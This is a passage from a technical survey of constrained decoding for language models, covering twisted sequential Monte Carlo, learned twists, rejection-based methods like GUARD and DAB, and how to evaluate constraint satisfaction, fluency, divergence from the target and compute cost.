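The guarantee holds only in the limit of many particles. With ten particles, the output is still biased. It starts with A 34% of the time on average, compared with the correct 31% and the 39% that masking with weights gives.

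A bad enough guide can make this remaining bias very large. Suppose the guide swaps the two predictions, giving 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. With enough particles, the output would still start with A the correct 31% of the time, but 97% of the proposals now start with A. With ten particles, 76% of runs contain no B, and the output starts with A 78% of the time, about as often as under masking with no correction. In the runs with no B, the effective sample size is at its maximum, as in the earlier case where every particle started with A, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

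### Contrastive twist learning

FUDGE-style training labels each prefix of a base-model text with that text's outcome and learns the probability of success. Zhao and colleagues propose a different loss, contrastive twist learning. For each prefix length, it compares the distribution of prefixes under the target with the twisted distribution, which gives prefix s a probability proportional to p(s)ψ(s). The loss is the KL divergence KL(target ‖ twisted), summed over all lengths.

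If exact samples from the target are unavailable, one training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of complete texts from the current proposal.
2. Weight each text by p(x)Φ(x)/q(x), using the true potential. The weighted texts approximate the target.
3. Weight the same texts' prefixes by p(s)ψ(s)/q(s). The weighted prefixes approximate the twisted distribution.
4. Raise log ψ on the first set of prefixes and lower it on the second.

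In the two-token example, the wrong guide's twisted distribution starts with A 63% of the time, while the target starts with A 31% of the time. The update therefore lowers log ψ(A) and raises log ψ(B), each in proportion to the gap of 0.32, and stops when ψ(B) is nine times ψ(A). The values 0.2 and 1.8 would work as well as 0.1 and 0.9, because a constant factor cancels in both the proposal and the relative weights, whereas a FUDGE classifier must estimate the actual probabilities.

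The two methods also emphasize different prefixes. FUDGE's training examples are sampled from the base model, so if success is rare, most of their prefixes are unlikely under the target distribution. Contrastive learning gives more weight to prefixes of successful texts, although this requires finding some first. It also heavily penalizes a twist that gives a near-zero score to a prefix that is likely under the target. In SMC, resampling would delete that prefix, and the sampler could not recover it.

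Reinforcement-learning losses pass information backward one token at a time. Soft Q-learning, the one in this comparison, trains log ψ(s) to match the logarithm of the average score one token later. It resembles CD-Q but works with logarithms, and it compares the twist with the true potential only at the end of the text. SIXO, another existing method, trains a classifier to distinguish prefixes of target texts from prefixes of base-model texts. The classifier's odds are proportional to Φ\*.

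### Comparing the training methods

Zhao and colleagues compared four ways to train a twist with two ways to train a proposal directly. The direct methods were PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and distributional policy gradient (DPG), which draws texts from the current proposal and uses importance weights to move it toward the target. The three tasks were:

- Toxicity: a 33-million-parameter story model continues "Once upon a time, there was a" for 20 tokens, and the potential is a classifier's probability that the text is toxic.
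- Sentiment: GPT2-Medium continues "I bought this" for 10 tokens, and the potential is the probability that the text is a one-star review.
- Infilling: the story model writes 15 tokens that have to lead into 10 given ones, and the potential is the probability of those 10 tokens.

The table shows the KL divergence in both directions for each task, averaged over five training runs. Each cell lists KL(proposal ‖ target) first, then KL(target ‖ proposal). The first is high if the proposal often writes texts that are improbable under the target, and the second is high if the proposal rarely writes texts that are likely under the target. All the figures are for the proposal before any weighting or resampling.

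| Training method | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.9, 8.9 |
| Soft Q-learning twist | 1.52, 1.42 | 0.94, 0.81 | 31.4, 15.0 |
| SIXO twist | 1.71, 1.98 | 0.73, 0.59 | 20.3, 7.4 |
| FUDGE twist | 3.24, 2.00 | 1.01, 0.77 | 60.9, 19.9 |
| DPG proposal | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.3, 4.9 |
| PPO proposal | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.4, 14.1 |

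The contrastive twist was best on sentiment in both directions. On toxicity it did about as well as DPG, while PPO was slightly better in the first direction and worse in the second. This is consistent with their losses, since PPO minimizes the first divergence and the contrastive loss is based on the second.

Importance sampling needs roughly e^KL particles, where KL is the second divergence. For the contrastive twist, that is about three particles for toxicity, two for sentiment and 7,000 for infilling. DPG would need about 130 for infilling. In one of the printed examples, the given ending began "others and make them feel safe". DPG generated "Mia loved to help" before it, while the contrastive twist generated "Mia liked to", which doesn't connect grammatically.

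FUDGE did worst among the twists on infilling and in three of the four other comparisons, but these tests used little training data. The toxicity runs used about 200,000 samples, while Yang and Klein trained their original guides on 10 million. FUDGE again learned noticeably more slowly in an easier infilling test with two tokens to write and one given. Its divergences were 2.62 and 0.90, compared with 0.47 and 0.25 for both the contrastive twist and SIXO. Soft Q-learning did better than those two (0.42 and 0.15), and DPG did best (0.16 and 0.14). PPO reached 0.52 and 1.09.

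Infilling is unusual because exact target samples cost almost nothing. The program lets the base model write a complete text and cuts it in two, and the first part is then an exact sample for the second. DPG and SIXO make good use of such samples. For toxicity and sentiment, getting exact samples requires slow rejection sampling. Zhao and colleagues did this in an additional experiment to see how much the approximate samples cost. The table shows KL(target ‖ proposal) after training on equal numbers of exact or approximate samples:

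| Training method | Toxicity, exact | Toxicity, approximate | Sentiment, exact | Sentiment, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist | 2.68 | 3.22 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Soft Q-learning twist | 3.24 | 3.49 | 0.94 | 1.76 |
| SIXO twist | 2.52 | 3.05 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| DPG proposal | 1.50 | 2.48 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

These runs were shorter, so most of the divergences are higher than in the main comparison. The methods rank almost the same way when the divergence is measured in the other direction. Exact samples helped in nearly every case, and on toxicity they helped DPG most. The contrastive twist therefore needed longer training to reach its good result on toxicity in the main comparison. DPG is the safer choice for a short training run or when exact samples are easy to get.

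### Resampling with and without a good proposal

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared decoding with and without resampling, using between 4 and 2,048 particles, and measured how precisely each sampler estimated Z. The target was 10-token story openings to which the classifier gave a toxicity probability above 99%. Finding one by rejection sampling can take hundreds of thousands of draws.

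Without resampling, a sampler that used the base model as its proposal generally found no text that met the constraint. Resampling with the learned twist fixed this, and with enough particles the samples were nearly exact. When the twist also proposed the tokens, the sampler reached the same quality with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no difference. Resampling at every token gave similar results to resampling only when the effective sample size was low.

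Resampling added nothing here, probably because the proposal already contained the twist's information and the texts were only ten tokens long. In longer texts, inconsistencies in the twist can accumulate over more steps, so this result may not hold there.

Training the twist took 5 million samples. Rejection sampling would have produced at most a few dozen qualifying texts from that many samples, so training soon saves samples when a constraint is so rarely satisfied.

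Matching the target closely is only as useful as the potential that defines it. In another example, twisted SMC produced a story about a girl who gets her thumb stuck in her shoe and has to go to the hospital. The classifier gave the story an 88% probability of being toxic, probably because of words such as "hurt" and "cry". The sampler had found text that the classifier rates as toxic but most people would not.

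### Training a proposal and rejecting its failures

A trained proposal can also be used without particles. In GUARD, Kim and colleagues train a copy of the base model to approximate the target, draw complete texts from it, and reject those that violate the constraint. Every output therefore satisfies the constraint, and better training reduces the number of rejections.

This raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6% when the text had to include the word "amazing", and from 0.5% to 30.6% when a gloomy story had to end happily. Training took 800,000 samples for the first task and 1.5 million for the second. Plain rejection sampling would have produced about 1,800 and 7,500 valid texts from those samples, so GUARD saves sampling only for someone who needs more than that.

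Unlike importance weighting, rejection doesn't correct the proportions among valid texts. Kim and colleagues prove that

KL(target ‖ proposal) = KL(target ‖ output) + ln(1/acceptance rate).

The first term on the right measures the remaining bias, and the second measures the extra sampling that rejection requires. Neither can be negative, so reducing the divergence on the left lowers the upper bound on both.

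In the two-token example, if the wrong guide chooses the first token, the base model chooses the second, and texts that fail are rejected, the acceptance rate rises from 26% to 39%, but only 16% of the accepted texts start with A, instead of 31%. This bias arises because the guide has already shifted probability toward B, and rejection then favors B again by the full factor of nine. In the formula, the divergence of 0.997 consists of 0.067 for bias and 0.930 for rejection. Weighting each accepted text by its base probability divided by its proposal probability would remove the bias, given enough samples.

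Kim and colleagues also tried independent Metropolis–Hastings, which converges to the target, but found it too slow to be practical. GUARD is therefore a reasonable choice when every text must satisfy the constraint and a small distortion is acceptable.

The way the proposal is trained affects the size of that distortion. Kim and colleagues compared fine-tuning on valid base-model texts, DPG, and a prompt that asks for the constraint. Fine-tuning had few examples to learn from and soon stopped improving. Prompting needed no training and gave a high acceptance rate, but the texts were far from the target. Prompted texts tended to use "amazing" near the beginning, whereas target texts had it almost anywhere. Prompted texts were also more alike, with a similarity score of 0.488, compared with 0.365 for target texts and 0.372 for DPG texts. The best method used the prompt only to start DPG, which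 gave DPG plenty of valid texts to learn from early on.

### When the twist rarely sees a success

Training twists also depends on a good starting point. In the 99% toxicity experiment, training had no signal until the sampler happened to draw a qualifying text. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, studied this problem with the same story model. Their potential was the toxicity probability raised to the tenth power, for which rejection sampling accepts only 0.06% of texts. A small twist network trained with the contrastive loss represented this target poorly.

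They solve this by fine-tuning the model on texts drawn with twisted SMC, which moves the starting point closer to the target. They then train a new twist for the fine-tuned model. To keep the original target, they multiply the potential by the text's probability under the original model and divide by its probability under the fine-tuned model. Without this correction, each round would push the output further toward high scores.

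The first round lowered KL(target ‖ proposal) from 7.97 to 7.03, and the second lowered it only to 7.02. By the e^KL rule, this reduces the number of particles needed from about 2,900 to 1,100. Most results used 50 particles, which is still far too few for faithful sampling by that measure. But even with few particles, the average toxicity came much closer to the target's, and the texts stayed varied. The method also did better than two common ways of fine-tuning the model directly on the potential.

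Another remedy is to train on a graded potential, which gives some signal even when every text fails. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a proposal to find a model's rare bad outputs, and then train the model to make those outputs less probable. In limited tests, a potential that rises smoothly as the reward falls worked better than a fixed threshold. They train the proposal with a less compute-intensive variant of the contrastive loss, which did best in preliminary tests among losses designed to cover the whole target. Coverage is important because the proposal should find many kinds of bad output. The proposal also has to keep learning alongside the model, because the model produces fewer bad outputs by itself as it improves.

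### Twists for mathematical reasoning

For reasoning tasks, the constraint is that the final answer is correct. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained a twist with the contrastive loss to predict whether an unfinished solution would reach the right answer. Training needs only correct final answers, not human ratings of individual steps. They resampled between reasoning steps, at most five times per solution and never in the first 50 tokens.

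Because a reasoning step contains many tokens, Feng and colleagues use the base model as the proposal instead of steering each token. This changes which twist is best, because Φ\* is ideal only with the ideal proposal. They show that with this proposal and a yes/no constraint, using the square root of Φ\* as the twist minimizes the variance of the weights one step at a time.

Suppose the base model writes both tokens of the two-token example without a mask, and the program resamples after the first. Resampling in proportion to Φ\* leaves an effective sample size of 26% of the particles, which is no better than not resampling. The size is low because few A particles succeed, and each one that does has nine times the weight of a successful B particle. Resampling in proportion to the square root of Φ\* instead reduces that ratio to three and raises the effective sample size to 34%. However,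 65% of the texts are valid with Φ\* and 44% with the square root, so Φ\* is better for someone who needs just one valid text.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH500), using two 7-billion-parameter models that are now far behind the best. Each method generated 240 solutions per problem and chose the final answer by a vote, either counting solutions equally or weighting them by a learned score. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

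| | Llemma, GSM8K | Llemma, MATH500 | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, independent solutions | 72.5 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Equal votes, twisted SMC | 78.1 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 55.6 |
| Weighted votes, best reward model | 79.2 | 43.6 | 89.5 | 55.2 |
| Weighted votes, twisted SMC | 80.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 60.8 |

The first two rows use the same voting rule, so the 3 to 6 point difference between them comes from resampling with the twist. On MATH500, 3 points is about 15 problems. Weighted voting with the learned values adds another 2 to 5 points.

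Two other twists did worse on MATH500 with Llemma. One came from a reward model that predicts the success of a different model's continuations, the same mismatch that affects guides trained on human text. The other judged only whether each step was correct, which is weak evidence of whether this particular model will finish the solution, and it gave no improvement. Using Φ\* itself instead of its square root also lowered accuracy. Sets of 10 to 80 particles all beat the methods without resampling, so the exact number mattered little. Feng and colleagues mention that steps of different lengths leave some particles idle until others finish, and suggest resampling after a fixed number of tokens instead.

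### A twist has to rank the competing particles

A twist can predict success accurately and still make SMC worse. Wang, Wang and Cai (October 2026) found this in *LatticeSMC* with models that generate dance and music in chunks of several seconds. They did not test text generation, but the reason for the failure also applies there.

All the particles in a run share the same prompt, and only differences between their scores affect resampling. A twist that only distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones can therefore be accurate overall without helping the sampler, like the guide that only detected dangerous questions.

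In the dance experiment, the reward measured how closely each chunk resembled the one two places earlier. With four chunks, the first two earn no reward, so a forecast of future reward should be especially valuable. Wang and colleagues used rollouts to train a twist, which explained 90% of the variance in future reward across prompts. Within a set of particles, they compared the twist's scores with those of an "oracle" that ran 16 rollouts from each particle. The correlation was −0.04 after the first chunk and 0.35 after the second.

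The next table shows how each twist changed the final reward with 32 particles, relative to SMC that used only the rewards observed so far. That baseline scored about 0.92, and the unsteered model 0.72.

| Twist | Correlation with the oracle after the first chunk | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on rollouts | −0.04 | −0.053 |
| Trained on weights within a set | 0.01 | −0.014 |
| Oracle, 16 rollouts per particle | 1 | +0.058 |

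The target distribution was the same in all three cases, so the losses come entirely from using a finite number of particles. On new prefixes, the learned twist was typically off by 4.3 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 70 in the weights, so resampling copied and deleted particles almost at random. A larger dance model had the same problem, with a loss of 0.018. Averaging several twists or making their scores less extreme only brought the result back toward that of SMC without a twist.

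The oracle shows that a good ranking would have helped, but its gain is measured without counting the compute used for the rollouts. With equal compute, adding particles helped more than running up to four rollouts per particle.

Wang and colleagues suggest checking, before training a twist, whether the prefix predicts the future reward. They generate several prefixes from the same prompt, have the base model finish each one several times, and measure how much of the variance in reward is due to the prefix. When the reward was how well music matched its description, the prefix explained 47% of the variance after one chunk and 66% after three. This reward can also be computed on unfinished music, and using that partial score as the twist raised the final score by 0.020 without any training. When the reward was how well dance moves matched the beat, the prefix explained at most 14% of the variance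 in the exponentiated future reward, which the ideal twist predicts, so even a perfect twist would give nearly the same score to every particle.

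## Checking the result: constraint satisfaction, fluency and compute

A steering method can meet its constraint every time and still write repetitive text, distort the base model's range, or cost more than drawing complete texts and throwing away the failures. The following procedure tests for all of these:

1. Choose prompts like those the finished system will receive. Draw about a thousand texts from the unsteered base model and count how many satisfy the constraint. The count estimates Z. For a yes/no constraint, the texts that pass are exact samples from the target distribution.
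2. Run the steering method on the same prompts, along with two simple alternatives: asking for the constraint in the prompt, and best-of-N with the same running time.
3. Grade all the outputs with a judge that played no part in the steering.
4. Compare fluency and variety with those of the base-model texts that passed in step 1.
5. If the proportions among valid texts matter, estimate the KL divergence from the target distribution.
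6. Record training cost, generated tokens, checker calls, memory and waiting time separately.

### When the classifier that steers also grades

Steering toward texts that a classifier accepts also selects for texts it accepts wrongly, and their share grows as the constraint gets rarer. Suppose a classifier accepts every text that has the desired tone and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. If half of the base model's texts have the tone, 99% of the accepted texts have it too. If only 2% have it, 67% of the accepted texts do. Measured with the same classifier, a perfect sampler would score 100% in both cases.

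Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, report scores from both the steering classifier and held-out classifiers. Their method, DAB, repeatedly revises a whole text instead of forecasting how a prefix will turn out. The base model first writes a response. DAB then uses the classifier's gradient to estimate which tokens would raise the score at each position, and samples one "bias token" per position accordingly. The base model writes the response again, with a penalty on each candidate token that grows with the distance between its embedding and the bias token's. After several rounds, DAB returns the response that best satisfies the constraint. Because DAB always picks the top token when writing a response and keeps only the best response, it searches for good texts rather than sampling from the target distribution.

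Three of the other methods in the test, MuCOLA, COLD and BOLT, also follow a classifier's gradient. LM-Steer instead learns a transformation of the base model's embeddings from training data. The table shows the average probability of positive sentiment according to each classifier:

| | Steering classifier | Held-out, Yelp reviews | Held-out, film reviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCOLA | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.899 | 34.8 |
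| COLD | 0.697 | 0.515 | 0.670 | 15.9 |
| BOLT | 0.903 | 0.747 | 0.878 | 9.9 |
| LM-Steer | – | 0.900 | 0.948 | 72.2 |
| DAB | 0.992 | 0.894 | 0.975 | 11.8 |

BOLT scores better than MuCOLA on the steering classifier but worse on both held-out classifiers. In the detoxification test, BOLT's toxicity on the steering classifier was about half of COLD's (0.065 and 0.136). On Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, the two had almost the same average toxicity for the worst text per prompt (0.264 and 0.266), though fewer of BOLT's texts were classed as toxic. DAB's worst-text average was still clearly lower, at 0.211.

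### Held-out judges and human raters

A held-out judge makes mistakes too, so one is not enough. When Lorandi and Belz graded GeDi's sentiment control with three classifiers, two gave it 95.0% and 97.6%, but the third gave it 81.0%. On real reviews, the third classifier correctly identified only 73% of the texts in one class, probably the positive one. It also gave the highest score to Prior CTG, a fine-tuning method from the same paper as the classifier. Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their scores with those in the original papers, which had each used a different single classifier, and found a correlation of only 0.31.

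Using the same classifier to steer and grade the text doesn't always inflate the result. In Glandorf and colleagues' 2025 study of grammar constructions, the FUDGE guides were based on the same classifiers that graded the texts. Under that grading, FUDGE raised the share of requested constructions by 16 points over prompting. When *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* regraded the same texts with GPT-5-nano, the gain was 15 points. The gain from combining FUDGE with fine-tuning shrank more, from 21 points to 15, which put FUDGE alone slightly ahead.

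As a check on GPT-5-nano's judgments, the texts from the first experiment were also judged by Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another developer, and the two agreed on 94.5% of them. People had written the steering programs in that experiment, whereas GPT-5.4 wrote most of those in the second. A second judge would have been more useful there, because GPT-5-nano comes from the same developer as GPT-5.4 and might share its misreadings.

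Eleven human raters graded a small sample from both experiments. For lines with six requested constructions, raising the number of particles from 2 to 32 increased the success rate from 43% to 60% according to the human raters, and from 28% to 67% according to GPT-5-nano. Each setting had only three texts, so the sizes of these gains are very uncertain.

### Counting rules that change the score

Success rates on the keyword test depend heavily on how success is defined. Each topic had four keywords, and Pynadath and Zhang counted a text as successful if it contained at least one. By that measure, BOLT succeeded 99.1% of the time and DAB 99.0%. With the same keyword lists, Lorandi and Belz found at least one keyword in 99% of BOLT's texts but all four in only 27%.

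Averaging over several requirements can hide complete failure. In the test that combined sentiment with topic, a system called Multi CTG averaged 37.5%. It got the sentiment right 50% of the time and the topic 25%, as guessing would with two sentiments and four topics. It got both right in only 12.5% of texts.

Toxicity papers often report the share of prompts for which at least one of several continuations is toxic. This share rises with the number of continuations. If each has an independent 3% chance of being toxic, the share is 26% with ten continuations and 53% with 25. Ahmed and colleagues used ten and the DExperts paper used 25, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

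When a method uses particles, the result also depends on which one the program returns. *Grammar Control for Language Learning* always returns the particle with the highest weight, but sampling from the target requires choosing a particle at random in proportion to its weight. In the two-token example with masking and ten particles, each B particle has nine times the weight of an A particle. Returning the heaviest particle would produce a text starting with B 89% of the time, while the target is 69%. This is harmless for a tutor's next line, but it would bias a simulation or a set of test cases.

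Sample size limits the precision of all these counts. A success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points when measured on 100 independent texts, and about 2 points when measured on 1,000. Texts from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so adding prompts improves precision more than adding texts per prompt.

### Why low perplexity can mislead

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under a scoring model. It is low for predictable text, including repetitive text. In the detoxification test by Ahmed and colleagues, beam search had a perplexity of 8.0, compared with 12.2 for ordinary sampling, and they attributed the lower perplexity to repetitive output. On film reviews, perplexity was 4.0 for beam search and 21.2 for ordinary sampling.

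Lorandi and Belz also report SLOR, a score that corrects for rare words, where higher is better. It takes the log-probability of the text, subtracts the log-probability of its tokens without context, and divides by the length. In the sentiment test, Falcon 40B, prompted without examples, had a worse perplexity than GeDi (1,911 versus 99) but a better SLOR. Excluding the two prompted chat models, perplexity and SLOR ranked the systems almost identically.

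SLOR does not detect repetition either. In the topic test, the older model CTRL had the best perplexity and the best SLOR, but only 4% of the two-word sequences in its output were distinct, compared with 62% for GeDi. A test of fluency therefore also needs a measure of repetition, within each text and across the set. For perplexity, the median is safer than the mean, which a few garbled texts can dominate.

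A rare constraint should raise perplexity. For a yes/no constraint, every valid text has p(x) = Z · g(x). The average of −ln p(x) over the target distribution is therefore the target's entropy, a measure of its variety, plus ln(1/Z). If valid texts are as varied as the base model's usual output, perplexity under the base model rises by a factor of

(1/Z)^(1/n),

where n is the number of tokens. For the earlier task of including "amazing" in 30 tokens, where one text in 435 succeeds, the factor is 1.22. For a one-in-a-million constraint on 20 tokens, it is 2. A method that met such a constraint without any rise in perplexity would probably be choosing only the most predictable valid texts.

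SConE's perplexity of 24 when steering toward toxicity, twice that of unsteered text, is therefore not necessarily a defect. To find out, one can score texts from the base model that happened to satisfy the constraint, as in step 4 above. If there are too few, relaxing the constraint slightly gives at least a rough reference.

Some increases in perplexity do indicate bad text. In Pynadath and Zhang's keyword test, MuCOLA and COLD succeeded every time, but their texts had perplexities of 475 and 242. A classifier for grammatical correctness scored these texts at about 0.2, compared with 0.73 for DAB's. But perplexities from different studies are hard to compare. For example, BOLT's keyword texts had a perplexity of 32 in this test and 1,298 in Lorandi and Belz's.

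A language model can rate the texts instead, but its ratings can also differ from human ratings. On the 27 lines that human raters saw from the second grammar experiment, GPT-4o's average rating for richness of content was 2.7 to 3.1 out of 5, depending on the number of particles. The human average was about 3.7 regardless of that number. GPT-4o rated FUDGE's texts higher for richness in that experiment, but the human raters did not see those texts, so it is unclear whether they would have preferred them.

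### Bounding the distance from the target distribution

Success rates and perplexity don't show whether valid texts appear in the right proportions. For a guide or a fine-tuned model, one can compute the probability q(x) of any complete text, and the two KL divergences are

KL(q ‖ g) = average over q of ln[q(x) / (p(x)Φ(x))] + ln Z,

KL(g ‖ q) = average over g of ln[p(x)Φ(x) / q(x)] − ln Z.

We can estimate the averages from samples of q and g, so only ln Z is still unknown. Zhao and colleagues find a lower and an upper bound for it.

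For the lower bound, one runs SMC or importance sampling many times and averages the logarithms of the resulting estimates of Z. Each estimate equals Z on average, but an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an overestimate of the same size raises it, so the average logarithm is at most ln Z.

The upper bound requires an exact sample from the target distribution. The program plants this text among the particles, with its tokens fixed in advance, and draws the other particles as usual. It ensures that at least one copy of the planted text survives every resampling. The planted text tends to have a high weight, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the average logarithm of the estimate is now at least ln Z. One planted text gives a noisy value, so it is best to average over several.

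The gap between the bounds also limits the sampler's error. SMC has no simple formula for q(x), because many different sets of particles can produce the same text. Zhao and colleagues show that the lower bound falls short of ln Z by at least KL(output ‖ target) and that the upper bound exceeds it by at least KL(target ‖ output), so the gap is at least the sum of the two divergences. Both bounds converge to ln Z as the number of particles grows.

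The next table applies this to the two-token example, using importance sampling without resampling. The swapped guide from earlier predicts 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, when the true values are the reverse. In all three cases, ln Z is ln 0.26, or −1.35.

| | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | True sum of the divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, 1 particle | −1.86 | −0.78 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Masking, 10 particles | −1.43 | −1.27 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
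| Swapped guide, 10 particles | −1.95 | −0.72 | 1.23 | 0.99 |

With ten masked particles, the gap guarantees that the error is small, and the true error is even smaller than the gap. The swapped guide shows why the planted sample is useful. In the 76% of ordinary runs where every particle starts with A, the estimate of Z is 0.08 instead of 0.26, and the effective sample size doesn't reveal the error. A planted text starts with B 69% of the time. When it does, it has 81 times the weight of an A particle, which widens the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

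Each prompt has its own target distribution and so needs its own exact samples. If texts that satisfy the constraint are so rare that rejection sampling can't find any, only the lower bound is available. With a yes/no constraint, KL(q ‖ g) is infinite for any method that can violate the constraint, including GeDi and FUDGE. For such methods, it is better to report the success rate and measure the divergence among the valid texts only.

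### Does better sampling give better answers?

Loula and colleagues tested whether methods whose output is closer to the target do better on real tasks. They estimated ln Z − KL(output ‖ target), which rises as the output gets closer to the target. Z differs between problems, so the values are comparable only within one problem. They chose the problem with median accuracy in each of their four tasks and ran each method 100 times with ten particles.

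Methods with importance weights were significantly closer to the target than methods without them in all four tasks. Resampling brought the output significantly closer for data science and goal inference, but not for molecules or SQL.

Loula and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with their accuracy results, but the two agree only partly. With the slow checks in place, weight correction did not significantly improve the scores for goal inference or molecules, and resampling improved the molecule score without significantly changing the divergence. A single problem may not represent its task. Also, matching the target distribution more closely improves answers only if that distribution favors good ones.

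Their second test addresses that condition. They grouped particles with equivalent meanings, added up the weights in each group, and measured how strongly this total correlated with the score on the task:

| | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and weight correction | 0.138 | 0.218 | 0.217 | 0.810 |
| With the slow check | 0.677 | 0.570 | 0.289 | 0.796 |
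| With the check and resampling | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.370 | 0.810 |

For SQL, the total weight is a good guide to correctness even without the check, so a system could use it to decide when to ask the user for clarification. For data science it is a poor guide, probably because the check detects crashes but not wrong results. Part of the increase in the other two tasks is almost automatic, because the check gives some failing outputs a weight of zero and those outputs also score zero on the task. A stricter test would measure the correlation only among outputs that pass the check.

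### Five kinds of cost

A single figure for "compute" hides important differences between methods:

- Training includes generating and labeling texts as well as fitting the guide.
- Generated tokens include those in discarded particles, rejected texts and rollouts.
- Checker calls, which often run on CPUs, can leave the GPU waiting.
- Memory must hold the base model, any guides, and the stored activations of every particle.
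- Waiting time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel.

The extra memory that guides need is easy to predict. GeDi's two guides, for sentiment and topic, added 3 GB to GPT2-XL's 6.4 GB in Lorandi and Belz's test. Particles need more memory as their number and length increase. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* measured peak memory for Llama 3.1 8B on a 40 GiB GPU. The peak was 15.8 GiB with one particle, 26.2 GiB with eight, and about 39 GiB, close to the GPU's limit, with both 16 and 32. Qwen 2 0.5B, running on a CPU, needed 2.3 GiB for one particle and 5.0 GiB for 32, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

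Published generation times often reflect the software more than the method. In Lorandi and Belz's test, LLaMa2 70B with a simple prompt took 1.91 seconds per text, less than GeDi took with a far smaller base model. BOLT took 23 seconds per text for sentiment and 289 for keywords. Pynadath and Zhang measured 9.5 tokens per second for BOLT and 23.2 for DAB, which avoids passing gradients back through generation.

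Using particles can even speed up decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and a large model checks them in one pass and rejects the draft from the first unsuitable token onward. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* uses the small model as the proposal and replaces rejection with weighting and resampling. On several GPUs, this was 5.2 times as fast as ordinary decoding and 2.36 times as fast as the best existing speculative decoding. The method doesn't impose a constraint by itself, but it shows that extra particles can use GPU capacity that would otherwise be idle.

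### When training a guide pays off

The following calculation uses round numbers for illustration. Suppose a guide needs 10 million training texts from the base model, as FUDGE did for couplets, and then generates text with 1.6 times the base model's compute, as GeDi did. The alternative is a sampler that needs no training but runs ten particles, using ten times the base model's compute. One unit of compute is the amount the base model uses to generate one text, and the training texts are as long as the texts users request.

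After R requests, the guide has cost 10,000,000 + 1.6R and the sampler 10R. The two are equal when R = 10,000,000 / 8.4, or about 1.2 million requests. Below that number, the sampler is less expensive. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million requests |
| Batching makes ten particles cost 3.5 times as much as one text | 5.3 million |
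| Half the base cost is reading the prompt, which particles share | 2.6 million |
| Batching cuts the cost of each training text to a quarter | 300,000 |
| The guide needs only 200,000 training texts | 24,000 |

The factor of 3.5 comes from Lipkin and colleagues' SQL test, where ten complete texts took 2.8 seconds and one took 0.8. This saving depends on spare GPU capacity. A busy server batches requests from many users, so ten particles there would displace other work and use closer to ten times the capacity of one. Caching saves computation more reliably because the program processes the prompt only once for all the particles.

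The calculation leaves out fitting the guide, human labels and checker calls. It also assumes that the two systems produce equally good text. A company with one constraint and millions of requests a day would break even on training almost immediately, but one whose customers each bring their own constraint would have to break even separately on each.

### Direct comparisons of guides and samplers

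Few published tests compare a learned guide with a sampler on the same task, with the same base model and the same budget. The table includes the main partial matches and some broad comparisons that omit one side:

| Source | Learned method | Sampling method | Same task and model | Same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Contrastive Distribution Matching* | Learned twists | SMC with sampled estimates, best-of-N | Yes, a diffusion model | Yes, during generation |
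| *Grammar Control for Language Learning* | FUDGE | SMC with checking programs | Yes | No, one text against up to 32 particles |
| Zhao and colleagues | Twist as proposal | Importance sampling from the base model | Yes | Equal particles, training not counted |
| Mudgal and colleagues | Blockwise prefix scorer | Best-of-N | Yes | No, 6 candidates per block against 50 texts |
| Dang and colleagues | Stand-in model inside SMC | SMC with masking | Yes | Equal particles, unequal time |
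| Feng and colleagues | Twisted SMC | Voting over independent solutions | Yes | Equal number of solutions |
| Wang and colleagues | Learned twist | SMC with observed rewards | Yes, dance and music | Equal particles, training not counted |
| Loula and colleagues | None | SMC, importance sampling | Yes | Equal particles |
| Ahmed and colleagues | None | SConE, best-of-N | Yes | No |
| Lorandi and Belz | GeDi, DExperts and others | None | Same tasks, different models | No |
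| Pynadath and Zhang | LM-Steer | None (DAB and others revise whole texts) | Same tasks | No |

*Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* comes closest to a fair comparison. It tested methods for generating toxic text on 15 prompts, with 20 runs of each method. At equal compute, the paper's own learned twist did best, followed by an existing method with a learned twist, SMC with sampled estimates, and best-of-N. The paper's method also scored highest on a held-out classifier trained on a multilingual dataset. SMC that used classifier gradients fell behind because computing them took too long.

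The base model was a diffusion model, so the result may not carry over to models that generate text from left to right. Rollouts from those models take one pass per token, which could make a learned estimate even more attractive. But the dance experiment by Wang and colleagues showed that a learned twist can make SMC worse when the final reward is hard to predict from the prefix.

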